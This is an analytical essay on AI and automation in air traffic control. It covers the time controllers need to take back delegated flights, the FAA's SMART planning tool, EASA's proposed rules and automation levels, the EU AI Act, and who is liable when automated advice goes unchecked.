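A controller who can easily take back one flight from the software may not have time to take back sixteen at once. In the earlier illustration, the controller needed 15 seconds to understand each aircraft and had 206 seconds before two of them came too close. If she already understood her own five flights, she would need 240 seconds for the other sixteen, about half a minute too long. A controller who had been supervising all 21 flights would need even longer, 315 seconds. On these assumptions, she could safely delegate no more than 13 flights at a time. The software could enforce such a limit once a provider had measured the real times.

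A failure could also prevent the software from warning controllers that it has failed. One of DLR's seven controllers wanted the software to hand back its flights if the system failed, but it might be unable to do so. A separate alarm would have to detect that the software had stopped.

Whether sharing the traffic creates a buffer depends largely on how the provider uses the time saved. Suppose a controller can safely handle 20 flights alone and 30 with the software's help. If the provider keeps the limit at 20, she has time to spare on ordinary days and can manage alone when the software fails. If it raises the limit to 30, a failure can leave her with ten flights too many. A limit of 24 might be a sensible compromise if a colleague could quickly take four flights.

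According to de Rooij and colleagues, the time ARGOS saves could allow the same number of staff to work larger or busier sectors, and in the long term, software might replace one of the two controllers who now work together on a sector. The remaining controller could spend her whole shift on complex traffic and be in excellent practice, but she would have nobody beside her to notice a flight she had missed or to take half of the traffic when the software stopped. Before approving such a change, a provider could have pairs of controllers and single controllers work the same heavy traffic with the software, switch it off without warning, and compare how many flights each pair or single controller could safely take back.

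## SMART: the US traffic-planning tool launched in 2026

In September 2026 the FAA began using Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an AI system that plans traffic before aircraft depart. SMART manages traffic flow and can influence how many aircraft reach a sector at the same time, but it does not separate aircraft or give them instructions. It can therefore change how much room a controller has without taking over any of her flights or tasks.

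### What SMART predicts and recommends

The FAA awarded the contract for SMART in June 2026 to Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company that had made similar software for airline dispatchers. The contract runs for 12 years, is worth about $875 million, and also covers a new main system for the FAA's national command centre. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes SMART as an enhancement within that system, which balances traffic with capacity and replaces a decades-old one.

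SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where there will be more flights than the airspace or airports can handle, and recommends other routes or departure times. The "conflicts" that the FAA says SMART identifies are mostly between schedules, such as too many flights due in the same airspace at once, rather than between two aircraft.

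The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a two-page fact sheet, calls the system a "planning layer" and says it will help controllers separate aircraft, which remains their responsibility. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The two accounts are compatible, because controllers have an easier job when their sectors are less crowded.

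In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, Pope (2026) describes how specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

These managers may therefore reject a recommendation, but under the procedure, the controller who will handle the traffic has no such choice. She has the same options in her sector as before, though the number of aircraft she handles may differ.

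### From three airports to 22 centres

SMART began limited operations on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Shepardson reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool in DC-area* that the FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and routes before departure.

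On 10 November the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. It reported that the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. This amounts to fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours. That is a reasonable start for a limited trial, but a small sample to justify a national expansion.

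The savings are also hard to interpret. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the FAA did not explain how it calculated them, what it compared them with, or how often facilities accepted the recommendations. Any saving depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the reroute. If SMART predicted a 20-minute delay that would not have happened, rerouting the flight would look like a success. An average over rerouted flights also omits any delays that the reroutes caused to other flights.

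The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that members of Congress had asked for details of the evaluation and for the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. According to the article, the FAA's November announcement of the expansion did not address their questions about testing and training. The announcement came 50 days after the launch, so if the evaluation began at launch, the FAA decided to expand before it was over. The FAA may have had good internal results by then, but it has not shown them to the members of Congress who asked.

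### Planning for 12 aircraft or for 15

Suppose a sector can take 15 aircraft at a time, and a storm cuts that to 11. (All figures in this example are invented.) The controller has to move one aircraft elsewhere if planners had scheduled 12, and four if they had scheduled 15. At the 30 seconds per flight assumed earlier for finding a route around clouds, moving four takes her two minutes instead of half a minute, while the other 11 aircraft also need attention.

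Better prediction could encourage planners to schedule 15 aircraft in the sector instead of 12. They leave three places free because flights run early or late, so a plan for 12 may put as many as 15 in the sector. If SMART predicted arrival times perfectly, they could schedule 15 without overloading the sector on a clear day. If it cut the possible error to one aircraft, they could schedule 14. But the three free places also protect the controller when storms, radio failures or other problems reduce the sector's capacity, and better predictions of arrival times do not make those problems less likely.

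SMART could also have the opposite effect. If it predicts the storm two hours ahead, planners can hold some flights on the ground or reroute them, so that only 11 arrive. The controller then has no aircraft to move. This is better for her than the old plan for 12, whether the original schedule had 12 aircraft or 15.

Which effect is larger depends on how many storms the tool misses. Suppose 40 storms hit the sector in a year, and planners foresee 20 of them in time without SMART and 36 with it.

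| | Storms not foreseen | Aircraft to move in each | Aircraft to move in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SMART, 12 planned | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| With SMART, 12 planned | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| With SMART, 13 planned | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| With SMART, 15 planned | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Even with 15 aircraft planned, controllers move fewer aircraft over the year than they did without SMART. The yearly total would be 20 if the tool missed five storms and 24 if it missed six. To plan for 15 without adding to the controllers' yearly total, planners would need to foresee at least 35 of the 40 storms, up from 20.

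SMART also changes the controller's task in a way the total doesn't show. Without SMART, she has to move a single aircraft every two or three weeks, which is manageable and keeps her in practice. With SMART and 15 aircraft planned, she has to move four at once about every three months. Moving four may be more than four times as hard as moving one, because each new route has to avoid the others.

The best policy in the table is to keep planning for 12, but that gives airlines no extra flights on clear days. A provider could instead use part of the extra capacity. Planning for 13 would fill one of the three free places and still leave the controller much better off than before.

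She also needs somewhere to send the aircraft. If a neighbouring sector with room for 15 has only 9, it can take all four. The Department of Transportation complains that the present system does not use "large amounts of available airspace", and SMART is supposed to find it. Spreading flights out helps when one sector is overloaded and the next is half empty. But if planners then fill both sectors, the second can no longer take aircraft from the first.

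SMART's long range could make this more likely. Flying Magazine's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reports that officials want SMART to predict airspace conditions up to six months ahead. At that range it can compare schedules and find room in quiet hours, but nobody can forecast which afternoon in July will have a thunderstorm over a particular sector. Airlines would add flights months before anyone could know about the storm, and planners would have to remove them on the day.

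### Why improvements tend to become extra output

Woods argues that organisations tend to use an improvement to do more, and faster, until they are as close to their limits as before. He calls this the law of stretched systems. It makes Rasmussen's point about pressure for efficiency more specific by predicting how organisations will use a tool that works. The more places SMART frees in a sector, the more tempting it becomes to fill them with more flights.

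This is because an airline can calculate how much it would earn from three more flights this afternoon, but nobody knows how much three empty places are worth until a storm arrives. Even then, nobody may notice the benefit if the controllers cope well. A manager who keeps the places free has to justify the lost earnings for a benefit that may not appear for months.

The FAA's stated aims give this prediction some support. In its fact sheet, the FAA promises to maximise the use of existing capacity and create room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. The Department of Transportation's announcement lists more airspace capacity among the main benefits, and in it the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, promised that the new tools would ease controllers' workload. SMART could allow more traffic and ease workload if it found enough unused airspace. Otherwise the FAA will have to decide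 how to divide the gain between the two, and neither document explains how it would do so or sets a minimum number of places to leave unfilled.

But "law" is too strong a word for what Woods describes, because it does not predict how much of an improvement an organisation will use up, or how quickly. Traffic can also grow for other reasons, such as cheaper tickets, and a busier sector would then seem to confirm the law even if SMART had nothing to do with it. Using some of the gain is not necessarily a mistake, since passengers benefit from more flights and the table shows that controllers can still end up with fewer aircraft to move.

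Some uses of SMART would also work against the tendency. Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes Bedford telling a Senate hearing that the FAA needs to manage traffic instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want". If the FAA used SMART to persuade airlines to move flights out of the busiest hours, controllers would have more slack at the times when they have the least. But in October, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026), Bedford said that the FAA did not intend to "nationalise" schedules and would only make recommendations. An airline that gives up a popular departure time may lose passengers to a competitor that keeps one, so recommendations may achieve little at the most crowded times.

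SMART has data on how many controllers are on duty, so planners can send fewer flights to a short-staffed centre. A manager could also use the data to find the smallest number of controllers that the predicted traffic requires, and schedule only that many.

### The outage on launch day

On the day the FAA launched SMART, an equipment failure led the agency to pause flights across the Northeast, including at John F. Kennedy and LaGuardia airports in New York. Texas Public Radio reports that a circuit blew at the FAA's facility in Philadelphia, which also handles traffic for Newark. Staff tried to switch to a backup line, but an Amtrak construction crew in New Jersey had accidentally cut it.

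The outage was caused by a failure in the telecommunications lines, not by SMART, which had only just started limited operations around Washington. SMART could not have predicted the outage either, because weather and schedule data do not show where a construction crew will dig.

The outage does show why free places matter even when forecasts are excellent. Suppose a lost radio link, not a storm, cuts the example sector's capacity from 15 aircraft to 11. SMART gives no warning, so the controller has to move one aircraft if planners scheduled 12, or four if they scheduled 15.

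Bedford, by contrast, pointed out that the present network has a single backup for each line, and argued that cloud services would provide several paths for the data, FedScoop reports. This would protect against a cut cable, and perhaps a fire like Chicago's, but not against an error in software that all the paths lead to. An error of that kind stopped both of NATS's systems in 2023. SMART runs in the cloud and sends recommendations to all 22 centres, so one wrong forecast could affect many sectors on the same afternoon. Local managers could reject the recommendations, provided they had some other way of noticing that the forecast was wrong.

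A separate communications outage later led to a nationwide ground stop. Nelson, in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied on 13 November that SMART had caused it. An independent finding would be more convincing, because his department is responsible for the programme, but a tool that only makes recommendations is unlikely to cause a communications failure.

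### What the airlines, the sceptics and the controllers' union say

Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI" and says that people will always manage the airspace. The airlines are enthusiastic. ExecutiveGov quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying that it could greatly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and Delta's, Ed Bastian, as saying that his company was "actively engaged in the development process". Their trade association, Airlines for America, praised its potential to strengthen safety, increase capacity and improve efficiency. Airlines know what delays cost them, but they also gain directly from every extra flight, so their support is weak evidence of whether controllers will have more room.

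Dave Riley, a former controller who spent more than 20 years at the FAA, told NPR that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox". He played down fears about AI because controllers will still separate aircraft, but doubted that the tool would do much about the shortage of controllers. The FAA is still thousands short of full staffing, and many controllers work compulsory overtime. The Department of Transportation says staffing is at its highest level in a decade, and both statements can be true. The shortage matters for adaptive capacity because a good forecast can give a supervisor time to split a sector before a storm, but only if a second controller is available to take half of it.

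Members of Congress have mostly asked about testing and training. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen of them wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the programme. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports their concern that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information".

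That word fits SMART poorly. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes its software as predictive machine learning, not the generative kind that writes text and sometimes makes things up. A predictive model can still misplace a storm by fifty miles, and a confident wrong forecast could lead planners to fill the sector that is about to close. Davis also reports officials' claim that they tested SMART in phases and trained employees before the expansion. This contradicts part of what the lawmakers had heard, unless most of the training came after the launch.

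The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, neither supported nor opposed SMART. It said it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce. Nelson points out that the tool may still have been tested. Individual controllers may also have helped without the union. But Delta took part in the development while the controllers' union did not, and IFATCA advises involving users from the beginning.

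Leaving NATCA out matters less for a planning tool than it would for one that separated aircraft, because controllers do not operate SMART. But they know things that would help its designers, such as which sectors become difficult well before they reach their official limit, and which neighbouring sectors can take extra traffic during storms. Without this knowledge, a plan could assign sectors more traffic than they can handle in practice.

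### Data that could show which effect is larger

Delay figures alone cannot settle whether SMART gives controllers more room. Delays would fall if planners avoided overloads, but they could also fall if planners filled every free place on clear days and left controllers with more to do in the few storms that nobody foresaw. The FAA would have to publish figures for individual sectors:

| Measure | If controllers gain room | If planners use the room up |
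|---|---|---|
| Planned aircraft as a share of the sector's limit | Steady or lower | Higher |
| Aircraft that controllers must move in storms nobody foresaw | Fewer or the same | More |
| Free places in neighbouring sectors at the same time | Steady or more | Fewer |
| Controllers available to split a busy sector | Steady or more | Fewer |

The second measure is the most direct, and the worst cases matter more than the average. In the example, the average over all 40 storms would improve from 0.5 aircraft per storm to 0.4, even though the controller's worst afternoons had become four times as demanding. The FAA would also need to record how often SMART missed a storm and how often it predicted one that never came. Frequent false alarms would delay flights unnecessarily and might lead managers to reject good recommendations.

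It would help to know why managers reject recommendations as well as how often. A high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. If managers briefly noted their reasons, analysts could compare the rejected recommendations with what happened afterwards.

The FAA cannot simply compare 2027 with 2025, because traffic and weather change from year to year. A slower expansion would have let the FAA compare centres that had SMART with those that did not. Now that SMART covers all 22 centres, the FAA could match days with similar storms and schedules before and after the launch. It could also withhold minor recommendations at random and see what happens to those flights. This would delay a few of them by ten minutes each, but it would show whether the reported savings are real.

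Most of the necessary data should already exist, because SMART collects traffic volumes, weather and staffing. The exception may be data on which aircraft controllers move on their own initiative. Someone would have to find the instructions for those moves in the radar and radio recordings and separate them from routine route changes, preferably with help from controllers who know the sector.

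## Rules on human oversight of AI in air traffic control

Managers are allowed to reject SMART's recommendations, and most rules on AI give someone a similar right. But this right helps only if the person notices the software's mistake, knows what to do instead and still has time to do it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, has made the most detailed attempt to turn these conditions into rules for aviation.

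In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers software that learns from data and either assists people or works alongside them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build these general specifications into the regulations for each part of aviation. Those regulations include the ones on air traffic services and controllers' licences.

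None of this is binding yet. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the first NPA as a proposal and did not include the second in its list of recent work. There is no sign that either had taken effect by December 2026.

### EASA's levels, from assistance to autonomy

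EASA sorts AI into four levels by how it shares work with a person. The agency uses concept papers to develop its ideas before writing rules, and its latest one divides the levels further. The sublevels below are taken from mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes that paper.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
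| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Makes and carries out some decisions to help the person reach her goal | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Does the same, but shares the goal and its picture of the situation with her | Oversees it, and remains mainly responsible |
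| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing |

EASA's level numbers do not match SESAR's. SESAR's level 2, where the controller has the final say on each proposal, corresponds to level 1B on EASA's scale.

Some demands apply at every level. A developer has to declare the conditions that the system can handle, which EASA calls its operational domain. Engineers can trace the behaviour of conventional software to a written requirement, but not the behaviour of software that has learned from examples, so the declared domain serves as a substitute. EASA suggests that regulators ask for evidence from normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and for a plan to detect declining performance in use.

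Explanations have to suit their audience. A controller needs a little information at the right moment, whereas engineers and accident investigators need a detailed technical account. This agrees with what controllers asked for in the CODA workshops.

EASA also writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants the person to have a workable role, with training, alerts, override and recovery, and suggests asking whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations. Much of this resembles IFATCA's position. But EASA's paper suggests questions for a regulator to raise and does not define a satisfactory answer.

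### A conflict adviser that gains authority

Suppose a provider introduces a machine-learning tool that recommends how to resolve conflicts. For the airliner climbing through another aircraft's level, it recommends stopping the climb at 31,000 feet. The controller decides and gives the instruction herself, so the tool is at level 1B. Its developer would have to declare, for instance, which sectors and how much traffic it can handle, and whether it still works when a storm closes half a sector. If the tool fails, she still has only her own work to do, though she may have come to rely on its recommendations.

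Two years later the provider lets the tool send instructions to aircraft by data link. This raises it to level 2A, and the controller must be able to override it at any time. EASA also expects more of the software at level 2. According to IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), under EASA's 2024 guidance such a system should be able to ask the controller to cross-check a decision and to respond when she rejects a proposal. It should also detect when she makes a poor decision under time pressure, then warn and help her. On the night of the Überlingen collision, such a warning might have helped the Zurich controller, who did not know that he was contradicting TCAS.

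A controller who has the right to override the tool may still do so too late. Suppose the tool wrongly clears the airliner to climb, and the two aircraft will be too close in 80 seconds. In the thunderstorm example, noticing the problem, speaking and changing level took 90 seconds. At that pace, the aircraft would lose separation even if the override worked and the controller used it correctly. The developer could reduce this risk by holding the tool to NATS's rule that each instruction must stay safe by itself.

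Finally, the provider lets the tool run the sector alone at night, with a controller on call. This is level 3A, which NPA 2025-07 does not cover. So far only the concept paper covers it, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on that paper until 12 August. The on-call controller would depend on the tool to alert her, and the tool may not detect a problem, which is also the weakness of SESAR's level 4.

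For level 3, the concept paper also proposes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. This could work well against simple faults, since software does not have the lapses of attention that people have when they are bored or tired. But the monitoring system could fail in the same way as the system it monitors, as NATS's backup did.

EASA's levels describe who makes the decisions but don't account for how much traffic the controller handles. If the provider had raised the sector's capacity while the tool was still at level 1B, the controller would have kept every decision but might have lost the ability to manage without the tool. A level 2 system in a half-empty sector might leave her more room to manage without it.

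An older EU regulation, 2017/373, may protect controllers better. It requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their "functional system", which includes procedures and people as well as equipment. Removing the second controller from a sector should therefore require an assessment even if the software stays the same.

Whether the AI rules apply also depends on how the software works. EASA's concept paper distinguishes AI from traditional programs, in which people write every rule. ARGOS, the Maastricht system, uses hand-written rules, so its decision-making might fall outside the AI rules even when it runs night traffic by itself. It would still need approval under ordinary aviation rules. But a controller who has to take over from ARGOS faces much the same problem as one who takes over from a neural network.

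### How the EU AI Act applies to aviation

IFATCA told its members in 2026 that the AI Act includes aviation legislation among high-risk systems, and that aviation will therefore have to comply with certain rules. The text of the Act only partly supports this.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of one, if a law listed in the Act's first annex covers the product and requires an independent assessment. The list includes the EU's basic aviation regulation, but only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment. Second, the system can serve a purpose listed in the third annex, such as acting as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas or electricity. The third annex does not list air traffic management. Software that separates airliners therefore does not clearly fall into either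 group.

Even for the aviation products on the list, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and these do not include the duty of human oversight. Article 108 links the Act to air traffic control by amending the basic aviation regulation. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting rules on AI safety components in several areas of aviation, including air traffic management. IFATCA is right that these requirements will affect controllers, but through aviation rules that do not exist yet.

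Article 14, on human oversight, is the most important requirement here. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. But Article 14 sets no time limit for any of this, and aircraft keep flying after the software stops.

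Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for oversight by "natural persons", which EASA's delegated oversight seems to contradict. EASA has some latitude because aviation rules only have to take the article into account.

The amendments of 2026 mainly changed the timetable. The European Commission had expected most of the high-risk provisions to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The first date applies to the uses listed in the third annex and the second to products. Neither is a deadline for air traffic control, which still depends on EASA's rulemaking. In its September paper, written after the amendments, EASA still treated Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation.

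The Act may apply more directly to an assistant that does only routine work than to software that separates aircraft. The third annex also lists systems that employers use to allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. CODA allocates tasks partly according to its estimate of the controller's mental state. If the annex covers this, CODA's provider would face the high-risk duties from December 2027, but providers of separation software would not. The Commission's draft guidance on classifying such systems was open for comment until June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

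### Advice for the FAA

The closest American equivalent is a guide for people who design and buy software, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025). It covers FAA systems that support air traffic control, flow management and equipment maintenance, and focuses on tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans.

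The FAA paid Ohio State University about $913,000 for the work. According to TRB's project description, *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML*, the project is meant to provide practical advice on roles, functions and displays that would help the agency avoid known pitfalls.

The guide has no legal force. Its sponsor, the FAA's Human Factors Division NextGen Portfolio Management & Technology Development Office, supplies information the agency can use in writing standards and regulations. A programme manager may follow the advice, and a later contract could make parts of it compulsory. The guide covers SMART because SMART recommends plans for managing traffic flow, but it does not oblige the FAA to show Congress that it followed the advice. The guide would also need additions to cover a tool that acts by itself.

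Other American documents fill little of the gap. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about AI in aircraft. The Department of Transportation's AI policy excludes products that the companies the department regulates use or develop (DOT, 2026). The FAA is part of the department and runs air traffic control itself, so the policy presumably covers SMART. The FAA both wants SMART and judges much of the evidence for it, a weakness that Europe's arrangement lacks.

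### Who answers for advice that nobody had time to check

Suppose, using invented figures, that the adviser at level 1B makes two recommendations for each aircraft and that 36 aircraft enter the sector in an hour. The controller receives 72 recommendations. Checking each one takes her 40 seconds, or 48 minutes in total. Giving each instruction and listening to the readback takes another 15 seconds, or 18 minutes in total. These tasks alone would require 66 minutes of work every hour, so she has to accept some recommendations unchecked, even though she formally makes every decision.

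This is a problem because, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a person can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the means to change it. If an organisation makes her responsible without giving her both, it creates an illusion of human control. The controller with 72 recommendations can reject any of them but doesn't have time to work out which ones she should reject.

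IFATCA holds that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for the errors of opaque automation that they had no influence over. It wants responsibility to depend on who actually has knowledge and control, so that designers, manufacturers, regulators and providers share it. Its formal policy is that a controller's responsibility should shrink in proportion to the level of automation and the loss of her ability to intervene.

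These two criteria can conflict. The adviser has a low level of automation, but the controller also has little ability to catch its errors. Her ability to intervene is the better guide, and using it would be consistent with IFATCA's advice that the industry stop using automation levels. The phrase "in proportion" also implies more precision than any court could achieve.

It is also IFATCA policy that a controller is not responsible if an automated system's resolution advice leads to a loss of separation. But IFATCA expects that if she rejects the advice because she is sure it is wrong, and the aircraft still lose separation, she would almost certainly bear the liability in practice.

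This would give her a reason to accept advice she doubts, even though she has the right to override it. If she and the software disagreed in ten cases, and she was right in six and the software in the other four, always following her own judgement would lead to four failures instead of six. But she would be held responsible for all four, and for none of the six if she always accepted the software's advice. IFATCA therefore wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool until the question of liability is settled.

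One argument against excusing controllers too readily is that they would have less reason to check advice if they never had to answer for accepting it. Some errors are also obvious. It would be fairer to judge a controller by what someone with her training could have noticed with the information and time she had. She should answer for ignoring an alarm or for clearing an aircraft into the path of another she could plainly see. If she could not have detected an error in time, it would be fairer to hold the provider responsible, because it decided how many aircraft and recommendations she would handle in an hour.

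Regulators have so far said more about developers than about controllers. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA holds the designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for systems meeting their requirements. This is sensible, but it does not cover a system that meets its requirements and still gives bad advice in a situation the requirements left out. EASA lists responsibility at the highest level of automation as a question for regulators to ask. Baumgartner, who thinks the industry has avoided the subject, regards NPA 2025-07 as a first approach to it.

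CODA's designers avoid part of the problem by leaving separation entirely to the controller. After the UK failure of 2023, Frequentis Comsoft argued that testing could not reasonably have found such an unusual combination. A developer of machine-learning software could make this argument even more often, because nobody can test every situation the software might encounter. The argument may be a fair defence against blame, but it is also a reason not to give the software authority where a rare error would be disastrous.

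### The law as it stands

No EU law specifies how to divide responsibility between a controller and an AI system. National courts decide, using general rules on negligence, employers' liability and defective products. Under these rules, courts can already hold others responsible besides the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the Zurich centre's operator, including three managers, of negligent homicide for the Überlingen collision. In the United States, injured people generally have to sue the government instead of the individual controller, because most controllers are federal employees.

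The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was not negligent, and a court may presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. This will help passengers and their families get compensation from a developer, but it does not settle whether a prosecutor may charge the controller. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

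Under European aviation's principle of just culture, front-line staff should not face punishment for decisions that fit their training and experience. The principle does not protect gross negligence or deliberate violations, or override national criminal law. IFATCA wants regulators to redefine terms such as "honest error" and "gross negligence" for work with AI. The hardest case may be a controller who accepts 71 good recommendations and one bad one without checking any. Her employer might call this negligent even though it assigned her too much traffic to have time to check them.

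### Recovery time, fallback capacity and skill

Three quantities largely determine whether a controller can use her right to intervene. EASA's paper and the AI Act touch on each quantity, and existing aviation rules address some of the same issues, but none of these texts sets a general minimum.

| Quantity | What rules and proposals ask for | What a provider could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to regain control | Alerts, override and recovery, with no time limit | Time from an unannounced failure to the first safe instruction, including for the slowest controllers |
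| Fallback capacity | Contingency plans and backup arrangements | Number of aircraft that the staff on shift can handle without the software |
| Skill retention | Recent practice, refresher training, attention to de-skilling | How well controllers resolve conflicts unaided, compared from year to year |

A regulator that checks only whether an AI system has a contingency plan could approve a plan as inadequate as Chicago's was in 2014. IFATCA's policy comes closer to requiring a number. It calls for a safety assessment of whether controllers could intervene in a disruption, with special attention to airspace capacity, traffic complexity and the available backup systems.

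Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the risk of de-skilling among the agency's ethical objectives, alongside privacy and bias. Aviation professionals raised the same concern in an EASA survey, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*. But lost skill is a safety problem for a controller who may have to take over 18 aircraft. A provider that assesses it mainly as a matter of ethics may offer staff a course without changing how many aircraft they supervise. Rules that count hours, such as the UK's 14 a month, also don't address the number of aircraft.

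IFATCA wants refresher training at least once a year. If a provider does not offer the necessary training and controllers' skills decline, IFATCA says the provider should reduce traffic to a level that matches their reduced skills when the system fails. This rightly connects capacity to skill, but cutting traffic is too slow to help immediately, so the provider would need to set the lower limit before the failure.

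Sectors and software differ too much for a single limit to suit every control centre, so a regulator could instead require each provider to measure its own recovery times and keep each sector's capacity within what its controllers can recover. This would mean fewer flights on ordinary days, and for a very reliable system the reduction might be out of proportion to the risk. EASA's principle that scrutiny should match the risk allows for such cases, provided that the evidence of reliability is good.

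Such measurements matter more because EASA's concept paper includes the idea that an AI system could qualify for a one-level reduction in the assurance EASA demands, within firm limits, if its developer shows that it makes operations safer overall. The idea is reasonable, since people also die when a safer system is kept out of service. But in the earlier invented comparison, automation led to fewer failures overall only when surprises were rare. An assessor who counted only routine conflicts would find a benefit whether surprises were rare or common.

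The concept paper would also let developers gather evidence from "shadow operations", in which the software runs without controlling anything. These can show how often the software makes good decisions, but not how well controllers take over from it, because the controllers are still doing all the work. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, by Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, proposes assessing the software and its users together from the early stages of design.
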